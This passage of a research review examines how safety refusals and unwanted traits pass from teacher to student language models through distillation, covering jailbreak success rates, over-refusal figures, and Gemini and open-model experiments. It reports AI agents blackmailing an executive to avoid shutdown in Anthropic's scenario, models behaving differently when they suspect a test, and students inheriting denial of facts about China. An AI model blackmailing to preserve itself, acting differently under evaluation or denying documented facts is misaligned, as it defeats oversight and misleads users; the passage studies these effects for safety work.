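- It reaches one conclusion, and the final answer does the opposite.

The classifier removed many of the traces with the other patterns but few with weak vacillation, whose share of the data doubled from 33% to 66%. Removing traces with the other four patterns brought no improvement, and attack success fell only when the researchers also removed those with weak vacillation. Such a trace looks safe because it contains nothing harmful and ends in a refusal, but it also shows the teacher taking the disguise seriously, and a student that copies this may go along with the request.

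Strict filtering would discard most of R1's original responses, since only 6.6% showed none of the five patterns. Asking for better traces was more efficient. An existing prompt instructed R1 to watch for legal and ethical risks. The researchers' stricter version added instructions to refuse immediately, to consider no alternative ways of fulfilling a harmful request, and to start the answer with "Sorry" if the reasoning called for a refusal. They also tried brief traces from GPT-4o, and traces in which GPT-4o checked the request against eight categories of harm. The table averages the results over the four students.

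| Safety data | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Mathematics and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1, no special instructions | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, told to watch for risks | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, told to refuse immediately | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harms | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

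Students evidently don't need long deliberation to recognize most harmful requests, but training them without any reasoning works poorly. Training on fixed refusals with empty reasoning traces didn't change the attack success rate for the 7B student. For Qwen3-14B, it lowered the rate to 1.3% but also lowered the model's programming score from 63.9% to 25.9%. One likely reason the 7B student didn't improve is that it still writes a trace when someone uses it, and its training data had no examples of getting from a trace to a refusal.

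The researchers also compared two teachers, R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the 7B student. When the teachers had no special instructions, the attack success rate was 38.0% for the student trained on R1's responses and 30.0% for the one trained on Gemini's. With the stricter instructions, the order reversed, at 6.7% for R1 and 14.7% for Gemini. The instructions therefore made more difference than the choice of teacher. The student copies the text it trains on, and the same teacher can write good or bad examples of refusing.

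Without the harmless questions, attack success in the 7B student fell to 2% or less with the better kinds of trace, but over-refusal reached 54.7%.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a more systematic way to teach a model to reason about safety. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, collected reasoning traces that referred to those rules, and removed the rules from the prompts. SFT on these examples taught the model to recall the rules and reason about them when they weren't in the prompt. In a final round of RL, a reward model that was given the rules scored its responses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and also declined fewer harmless ones.

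In OpenAI's method, the model writes its own training data. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested having a separate teacher write it. They used seven teachers (six models distilled from R1, plus QwQ-32B) and six small assistant models as students. Each teacher was given the safety rules and answered prompts from the same collection. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, removed harmful responses before training. The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts for the five students with a published starting score.

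| Teacher | Qwen2.5 0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 14B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.1 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 44.1 |
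| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 25.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 47.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 20.4 |

The method made most of the Qwen students safer, some of them dramatically. The 14B student ended up anywhere from 9.8% to 54.2%, depending on the teacher. But safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training prompts, yet the Llama student ended up at 47.3% with the 70B teacher and 11.0% with the 8B teacher.

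Distillation from QwQ-32B made four of the five students less safe, although the Llama student's rate of unsafe responses rose by less than two points. The 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen students also scored below 6% on GSM8K. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so these students may have copied QwQ's long reasoning and run out of tokens before answering. That could explain their low math scores and, if the classifier judged unfinished reasoning, perhaps some of the unsafe ratings.

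Small teachers had a different drawback, as they evidently passed on poor reasoning even when their refusals were adequate. The 14B student scored 87.1% on GSM8K after learning from the 32B R1 student, but only 44.2% after learning from the 1.5B one.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe responses to the starting models. When they sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, students that failed on the first attempt often gave safe responses in more than half of the eight. The unsafe responses also resembled the starting model's behavior more closely. To measure this, the researchers ran each response through both models and compared their internal activity at the last token:

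$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_S\cdot h_0}{\|h_S\|\,\|h_0\|}$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_0$ are lists of numbers that represent the activity of the trained student and the starting model at the same layer. Choosing the least similar of the eight responses cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, compared with taking a single response. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a set of academic questions.

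This is good evidence that training left the old behavior partly intact. It's weaker evidence that the old behavior causes the unsafe responses, because a refusal that discusses safety rules is an unfamiliar kind of text for the starting model. The measure may only be detecting refusals. If so, choosing the least similar response would also favor refusing harmless requests, and scores on mathematics and academic questions wouldn't show this.

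RL after distillation didn't reliably remove the problem. Among students of the 8B teacher, the 1.5B Qwen model improved from 26.5% to 10.2% on WildJailbreak, but the Llama model worsened from 11.0% to 34.1%.

### Safety data written by the student

A student that already knows how to refuse could write its own examples, as in OpenAI's method. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave harmful prompts to a frozen copy of each student, with an instruction that the prompt was harmful and should be refused. The copy answered harmless prompts normally. Llama Guard removed unsafe responses, and the student trained on the rest without the instruction. The researchers compared this with two datasets written by larger teachers, SafeChain's training set and STAR-1. R1 wrote the SafeChain set, whose prompts the researchers reused, and STAR-1 has 1,000 selected examples of reasoning about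 safety rules.

Each cell in the table gives a safety score, where lower is better, followed by average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests. The safety score averages the rates of harmful responses on three tests and the over-refusal rate.

| Student | Before training | R1's data (SafeChain) | Teacher's data (STAR-1) | Student's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
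| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

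Training on the students' own data gave the best safety score in six of the seven cases, with little or no loss of reasoning. R1's data made R1's own students somewhat safer but made three of the Qwen3 models less safe. On StrongREJECT's plainly harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 39.0% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 54.0% to 46.3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Training on R1's text brought the two models' rates fairly close together, as one would expect if both were moving toward R1's way of handling such requests. A classifier had approved that text as safe, but a classifier had also approved the R1 traces with weak vacillation.

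R1 wrote its responses without the instruction to refuse, so self-generation isn't the only difference between these datasets. When Lee and colleagues left the instruction out of their own method, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 21.3, slightly worse than before training. But that test also used a stricter filter, which kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 20% of the time has a 0.03% chance of passing, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time, so the student trained mostly on requests it already handled well.

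In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed only which model wrote the safety data. They had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each write a set, then trained each model on the other's. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's safety score rose by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when it trained on its own data. But both models got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difficulty of learning from a much larger teacher can't explain the loss.

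Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that a student's own text will change it less. Let $p_0$ be the starting model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the share of them that the safety filter accepts. Let $p_0^+$ be the distribution of the accepted responses alone. For any distribution $r$ made up of acceptable responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0)=-\ln\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0^+)$$

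If the filter accepts 20% of responses, the first term is about 1.61, and no choice of training data can avoid it. The second term is zero when the student trains on its own accepted responses, and positive when it trains on another writer's responses that are distributed differently from its own accepted ones. The instruction to refuse shifts the student's responses, so in practice the second term isn't quite zero for harmful prompts. The equation shows which target is closest to the starting model, but training on a closer target doesn't necessarily make the student safer.

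### What makes refusals transferable

Refusals seem to transfer best when the student can copy the decision along with the wording. A reasoning student can reproduce a short trace that recognizes the harm and leads straight to a refusal. The decision probably also needs to come early. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) had each student write its own responses while a frozen copy of the student, given extra safety instructions, scored every token. Most of the change was in the early tokens, where the model decides whether to comply. This fits the finding that R1's smaller students often settle the outcome in the first sentence of a trace.

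Training text that resembles what the student would write anyway also helps, mainly by protecting the student's other abilities. Erichson and Dong found that their method balanced safety and reasoning better than using an external teacher or a fixed set of responses the student had written earlier. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that leaving a model's own responses out of its safety training reduced its general reasoning ability. But a student can only write such examples if it already knows how to refuse, so a base model with no safety training would still need a teacher.

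A student can learn to refuse harmful requests without also learning to over-refuse, even from a teacher that refuses almost everything. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), a study of reasoning models that handle both images and text, training on external teachers' safety data made students refuse more harmless requests. But *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher altered so that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and its students showed no over-refusal on the same instructions.

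Most of these results come from students with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might handle nuanced refusals better. Many of the experiments also trained only adapters, which may limit both the safety a student gains and the abilities it loses. Erichson and Dong trained all the parameters and still found an advantage for self-generated text, so this result doesn't depend on training only adapters.

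The influence of the automated judges is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and Huang, used Llama Guard both to select training responses and to score harmful ones afterward, so a student could look safer partly because it had learned what that classifier accepts. In the o1-mini experiment, the judge, GPT-4o, played no part in choosing the training data, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels on 300 responses. People labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, a gap too small to explain Gemma's fourfold rise.

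## Traits that Gemini models pass to their successors

Deleting the training examples that show a teacher's bad habits often doesn't stop a Gemini student from picking them up. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report on why this happens in Gemini, the company's main family of models. The team studied three "hereditary traits" and found that two of them came largely from the model that wrote the training answers.

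The team had good reason to focus on training data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an earlier report in the same series, compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both kinds scored similarly on unsafe answers, over-refusal, cheating at programming tasks and several other measures. Later stages such as RL therefore seemed to have little effect on these properties, though the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. If SFT causes a bad habit, editing the SFT data should be an efficient way to remove it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list both reports under a program that aims to change the Gemini models people use.

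### Three traits and how to test for them

One trait is doubt about the current date. A model's training data ends months before people use it, so real news can look like fiction to the model. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user's account of Gemini 3 Pro, gives several examples. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model answered sensibly, but it wrote in its reasoning that search results from 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the results were simulated and that it was probably being tested. DeepMind's test for this doubt has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score is the share of responses in which a judge model finds doubt that the year is 2026, in either the reasoning or the answer.

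It is unclear how unusual this trait is. In a quick test, a reader of Google DeepMind's post found doubts about the date in two models from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, but not many more than in a Qwen model. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found none in 64 attempts with each of three public Gemini Flash models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but thought the test might be too weak to detect a low rate. The reader asked DeepMind to publish its prompts, which would help show how unusual the trait is.

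The second trait is distress. DeepMind adapted a test from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. A judge model scored the negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10. A mild apology gets 1 or 2, while capital letters, sad faces and incoherent text get 9 or 10. Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 5 or more, compared with below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent but apologized for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". DeepMind's score is the average intensity of negative emotion in the model's wording, and doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

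The blackmail test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model plays Alex, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive named Kyle is about to shut Alex down and is having an affair. Anthropic closed off the other options so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of trials. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. DeepMind used a modified version, and its score is the share of responses that a judge model classifies as blackmail.

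### Why a trait might survive filtering

DeepMind started with seven possible explanations. The last column of the table shows what each one predicts if a teacher without the trait answers the same prompts.

| Explanation | How the trait survives filtering | With a different teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the student generalizes from them to stronger ones | Trait disappears |
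| Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers carry the trait even on unrelated subjects, because both models began with the same initial parameters | Trait disappears |
| Known identity | The model learned in pretraining what Gemini is like, and the SFT answers tell it that it is Gemini | Trait disappears |
| Inferred character | The remaining answers fit the kind of assistant that has the trait, so the student takes on the whole character | Trait disappears |
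| Gaps in the prompts | The training prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining | Trait remains |
| Misleading prompts | The selection of prompts skews the model, however good the answers are | Trait remains |
| Pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait | Trait remains |

The explanations based on identity and character both draw on the "persona selection model", the theory that training a model on a set of answers leads it to act like the kind of assistant that would plausibly have written them.

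### The same prompts with different teachers

To test the explanations, the team used a method it calls "post-training diffing" to compare Gemini's SFT with that of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the three traits. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers: the original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set and ran the three tests on the resulting students.

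Research on the R1 students lacked this comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after Gemini 3 Flash, so it stands in for whichever models wrote Gemini's real training answers, and the comparison doesn't reconstruct how the released Gemini 3 Flash got its traits.

The student showed date disbelief and blackmail after training on Gemini's answers, but not after training on the original Olmo answers. When Kimi and GLM were also used as teachers, students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher. This makes it unlikely that something peculiar to the Olmo answers was suppressing the traits, although three teachers are a small sample for judging a trend.

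The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. Copying alone can't explain the higher blackmail rate, so the starting model or the training must also contribute.

Distress behaved differently, falling when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT data with the Olmo prompts, after which the choice of teacher made little difference. The cause could be a gap in Gemini's prompts or frustrated answers that Gemini gives only to prompts of that kind. To find out, the team would have to have other models answer Gemini's own prompts, which it has not yet done.

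Pretraining may also contribute to distress, because Olmo's base model showed significantly less of it than Gemini's after training on Olmo data. But Soligo and colleagues found similar levels in the base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, and traced the difference between the assistants to later training. When they had models continue a response from a neutral opening, strong distress appeared in 6% of continuations from the Gemma assistant, 2% from its base model and none from the Qwen and Olmo assistants. The two studies used different models and tests, so both findings could be right. Conmy found that distress did pass from teacher to student in a pair of open models, so DeepMind's result does not hold for all models.

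### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team next looked for the particular answers that carried date disbelief and blackmail. It began with random mixtures, using Gemini's answers for some prompts and the Olmo answers for the rest. If the trait grew steadily with the share $f$ of Gemini answers, a student's score would be

$$s(f)=(1-f)\,s_{\text{Olmo}}+f\,s_{\text{Gemini}}$$

where $s_{\text{Olmo}}$ and $s_{\text{Gemini}}$ are the scores of students trained entirely on one set. Date disbelief stayed close to this line. Blackmail was noisier, and a fairly small share of Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce it.

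The team then chose prompts by content, using a judge model to find those where either Gemini's answer or the Olmo answer had a given feature. The judge found 734 prompts with answers that mentioned a date, 540 with roleplay, 210 with refusals, and 2,327 with remarks about possibly being in a simulation. Another subset held 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset within the Olmo data. For most subsets, the team tried both replacing the answers and deleting the prompts.

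The table covers the date prompts, tested for date disbelief, and the roleplay prompts, tested for blackmail. Both showed the same pattern, though the table simplifies graded scores to "yes" and "no".

| Answers to all other prompts | What the team did with the subset | Trait appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Kept Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Gemini | Deleted the prompts | Yes |
| Gemini | Used the Olmo answers | No |
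| Olmo | Kept the Olmo answers | No |
| Olmo | Deleted the prompts | No |
| Olmo | Used Gemini's answers | Yes |

In the date experiment, replacing 734 answers removed the trait, even though Gemini wrote the other 9,266. Deleting the same 734 prompts had almost no effect. The team reports that removing examples of distress from Gemini's own SFT data failed in a similar way. Conmy later found the same contrast between deleting and rewriting roleplay prompts in open models.

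### Why the two methods differ

Deleting the date prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to respond to a date, so it has to generalize from Gemini's other answers, which evidently still lead it toward disbelief. Replacing the answers to the date prompts gives the student hundreds of examples of a different response, and these override the influence of the rest of the data.

All the date results are consistent with the student copying the responses in relevant examples in roughly the proportions it saw, and generalizing from the rest of the data when it has no such examples. This also explains why, in the random mixtures, the trait strengthens linearly with Gemini's share of the answers. If Gemini wrote 40% of all the answers, it also wrote about 40% of those that mention dates, so the student ends up about 40% of the way toward the full trait.

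Gekhman and colleagues found a similar contrast in their work on hallucination. When training stopped early, relabeling unknown facts as "I don't know" helped far more than removing them, because removing an example doesn't teach a model to behave differently.

Replacing the answers to the 734 date prompts can remove the trait, but the deletion results show that the trait doesn't depend on those prompts. Someone who saw only the replacement runs might wrongly conclude that the date answers were the sole source of the trait and that deleting them would remove it.

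This also helps explain why the usual methods of tracing a behavior to its training data can fail. They typically estimate what would change if a few examples were missing, but when many parts of the data can each produce a trait, removing any one of them changes little. Replacing answers has a larger effect and keeps the mix of prompts the same, so the student doesn't end up training on a small, unbalanced remainder. Google DeepMind compares this to activation patching, in which researchers study a neural network by replacing a signal inside it. They commonly use a signal from another input, because setting the signal to zero gives less reliable results.

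### Blackmail and roleplay

Blackmail is tied less closely to the roleplay prompts than date disbelief is to the date prompts. Changing the other subsets affected date disbelief no more than their size would predict, but changing almost any of them affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, under 1% of the data, raised the blackmail score. DeepMind suggests that many parts of Gemini's data can cause blackmail. But the blackmail scores were noisy even in the random mixtures, so small differences between subsets don't mean much.

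The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional situations, and that the student inherits this tendency. An earlier report in the series, Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, offers some support. It examined Gemini's reasoning in the blackmail scenario and two other tests of ethical behavior. Gemini often wrote that the situation looked artificial. It behaved better than usual when it took the situation for a safety test or a trap, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. In one blackmail trial, Gemini wrote that the puzzle's "solution" was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle".

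The team acknowledges that these are only correlations. The roleplay interpretation also fits the details imperfectly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly described the situations as puzzles or safety tests and seldom as simulations. If the interpretation is right, the student has learned something less alarming than a general willingness to blackmail people, but it could still cause harm because the model might also treat a real situation as a puzzle.

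Olmo's own score on this test means little, because Olmo may simply be too weak to try blackmail. To blackmail Kyle, a model first has to notice that it could, so

$$P(\text{blackmail})=P(\text{notices})\times P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{notices})$$

Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail, so its blackmail rate would be near zero even if it were willing to do it. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, in which every student started from Gemini 3 Flash's base model. The student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to blackmail after noticing. Its low score is therefore mostly due to a change in how it acted after noticing the opportunity.

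### What the results rule out

The experiments are strong evidence against the three explanations of date disbelief and blackmail based on pretraining or the choice of prompts. With the base model and prompts unchanged, these traits still appeared or disappeared depending on the answers. The experiments do not rule out explanations of distress based on the prompts.

Subliminal learning also looks unlikely, because it normally requires a teacher and student with the same initial parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. The student recognizing itself as Gemini would not easily explain why the three traits behaved so differently. If a single learned identity were responsible for all three, the student's distress should have followed the teacher's as well.

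That leaves mild examples and inferred character. The date filter caught any answer that mentioned a date, whether or not it expressed doubt, so any mild examples that survived it must have been less direct. They might have expressed a general suspicion that situations aren't real, but changing the 2,327 answers that mentioned a simulation affected date disbelief no more than expected. DeepMind takes the smooth rise in the random mixtures as mild evidence for inferred character. This evidence is weak, because a student that copied the date answers in proportion would produce the same line.

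A related project supervised by the same team suggests that deletion works when a behavior has a distinct source. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and trained it further on 25,000 examples. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to seven behaviors, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. They then repeated the training without the top 10% or 25%. For most of the behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it any less.

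Refusal was the exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems restored it. The other behaviors appeared to some extent after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned them from assistant-style text earlier in its training, so almost any assistant training would bring them out.

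They also checked their methods on data where they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked highest cut this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 13.9%. Filtering can work, but this was an easy case because the problem came entirely from one half of the data.

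Even replacing the training examples can fail to remove a trait. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from all of their training examples, but OLMo used bold just as often as before. If it had learned to use bold earlier, 25,000 plain examples may have been too few to change the habit. DeepMind's replacements worked on traits that depended on the SFT answers, but they might not work on habits a model learned before SFT.

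To use replacement, a developer also needs another model that lacks the trait and must identify which prompts to change. Those prompts were easy to identify for dates, but the link between roleplay and blackmail is much less obvious. DeepMind calls its results preliminary. They come from a single student model and 10,000 prompts, so the same subsets might not be enough in a full training run. The team also sees a potential benefit in inheritance, because if a developer can give one model a good trait, for instance through RL, later models may be able to learn it from that model's answers.

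## Distress, blackmail and political censorship copied between open models

Nobody outside Google can rerun the Gemini experiments, because they started from a base model the company has not released. Arthur Conmy, working independently, built a version in 2026 that anyone can run on open models. For his first trait, generating the teacher's answers cost about $3 and training a student on them cost about $30, not counting filtering.

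Conmy drew 20,000 prompts from the mix of ordinary tasks that Olmo 3's developers used for SFT. He had a teacher with a known bad trait answer them, then trained an adapter for the student, making one pass through the answers. In the main experiments, the teacher and student came from different model families, which mostly rules out subliminal learning.

### Distress without Gemma's name

In the first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned from the answers of Gemma 3 27B, which Soligo and colleagues had found prone to distress. Conmy used Soligo and colleagues' test, which scores distress from 0 to 10. Students that learned from Gemma's answers scored higher than a student that learned from Llama 3.1 70B's answers to ordinary prompts, so the distress depended on the teacher.

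Filtering did not remove the behavior. Conmy first deleted every training response that a judge scored 1 or more, about 1,000 in all, and the student still averaged 0.68. He then deleted every response flagged in any of three judge passes. This nearly doubled the number of deletions but lowered the average only to 0.63, and the results of repeated training runs overlapped between the two filters. Of the newly flagged responses, 93% scored 2 or lower in every pass, so the first pass had already caught nearly all the strong examples.

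The inherited distress was much milder than Gemma's. Many of the students' scores were from 1 to 4 and few were higher, though one student wrote "My mind is going around the drain". Gemma's students still scored higher than Llama's when Conmy divided the scores by the number of characters to adjust for longer responses, which would give the judge more text in which to find something negative.

One of DeepMind's explanations would suggest that the student was distressed because it had learned to think it was Gemma. To check this, Conmy trained a new student without the responses that contained "Google", "Gemma", "DeepMind" or one of three related names. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma when asked, but it was just as distressed, so a belief that it is Gemma is not the cause. The student might still associate Gemma's way of writing with distress without connecting it to a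 name. It can't have learned this association from the paper on Gemma's distress, which appeared in March 2026, after the release of Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

In DeepMind's experiments, the choice of teacher made little difference to distress, even though the prompts came from the same Olmo mix. Gemma 3 27B may show distress more strongly than DeepMind's teachers did.

### Blackmail in one student but not another

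In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails the executive in nearly every trial of Anthropic's scenario. Conmy used a version of the scenario in which the model's explicit goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's direction. The main student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already been trained as an assistant.

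| Student | Training data | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | None | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Gemma's answers, roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Gemma's answers, but Qwen3.5-9B's on roleplay prompts | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Gemma's answers | 0–1 |

The rise in Nemotron is well established, since the 25.8% rate comes from 450 trials over three training runs, and the rates in individual runs ranged from 21% to 31%. The 844 roleplay prompts made up 4.2% of the data, and deleting them or replacing their answers had much the same effects as with Gemini. Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the replacement answers, blackmails in 2% of trials.

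It is less clear why the Qwen student never blackmailed anyone. Conmy considered whether a base model lacks the tool-use skill the scenario requires, but both students used tools inconsistently and both engaged with the situation. The Qwen student, like Olmo, may rarely notice the opportunity. In one transcript Conmy published, it dismissed the emails about the affair as "Personal—Ignore" and sent a colleague a warning about strategy. The Nemotron student considered using the affair as leverage even in a trial where it decided against it. If these transcripts are typical, the Qwen student's low blackmail rate is weak evidence about its willingness.

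A third student, Llama-3.2-3B, was too weak for the test. In a first attempt, it wrote up to 80 emails, posing as every character in the story. With stricter instructions it stayed in its own role, but nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting symbols. Only one of 30 responses in the conflict scenario counted as blackmail, which is weak evidence about whether the trait passed on.

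### Censorship from answers that barely mention China

The next experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, which had supplied harmless answers in the blackmail experiment, as the teacher with the bad trait. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs, it refuses to answer or repeats the claims of Chinese state media. A user in the Hacker News discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, started by cgorlla, asked the model why Chinese Christians stay in underground churches and posted its reply, which said that the question rested on "significant inaccuracies" and that no such churches existed.

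Conmy measured this with 90 questions whose honest answers are unfavorable to the Chinese government, taken from a set by Casademunt and colleagues. A judge model compared each answer with documented facts and calculated the share of those facts that the answer denied. Refusals did not count as denials. The teacher denied about 44% of the facts.

Qwen's base model already showed a good deal of censorship before any distillation, so Conmy used the base version of Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

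| What the Llama student trained on | Facts denied (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | about 1 |
| Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts, China-sensitive ones removed | about 35 |
| Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts, plus 660 China prompts answered by Qwen | 48 |
| Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts, plus 660 China prompts answered by Gemma 3 27B | about 5 |

The student moved about four fifths of the way from its starting point to the teacher's level. The filter made little difference because it found only 4 China-sensitive items among the 20,000. Nearly all the training text that produced the denials was about other topics.

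The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the teacher matters. The two students trained on the same prompts and differed only in which teacher answered 660 of them, about 3% of the data, yet one student denied nearly ten times as many facts as the other. Since those 660 prompts were about China, this contrast shows direct copying. It also shows that a small number of honest answers can override whatever the student picked up from the rest of the data, much as DeepMind found with dates.

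The 35% is harder to interpret. The starting model had never been trained as an assistant, and a 3-billion-parameter model newly trained to answer every question might contradict facts it never learned. The 90 questions all concern China, so the score alone can't distinguish a student whose answers defend the Chinese government from one whose answers are wrong about many countries.

Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente have begun to extend the experiment. According to Conmy, their early results suggest that more general political content in the training data may be responsible. If so, the filter was too narrow, because an answer about press freedom or protest in another country could teach a student to side with governments without mentioning China.

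Conmy also found that MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but far more censored when he translated the questions into Chinese. A student that looks uncensored in English might therefore still censor its answers in Chinese.

### The finance experiment

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found the opposite in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They work at CTGT, a company that builds models for finance and other regulated industries. Potential customers there worry that a model distilled from a Chinese one will inherit its politics. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and then tested the student for censorship.

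Their test, LineageEval, has 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matches a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the 1980 Gwangju massacre in South Korea. Half the pairs are political and half concern economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at banks in Henan province. Four judge models from different American companies score each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully it deals with the facts. If $F$ is the average of the four scores, the censorship gap for a pair is

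$$\text{gap}=(100-F_{\text{China}})-(100-F_{\text{control}})=F_{\text{control}}-F_{\text{China}}$$

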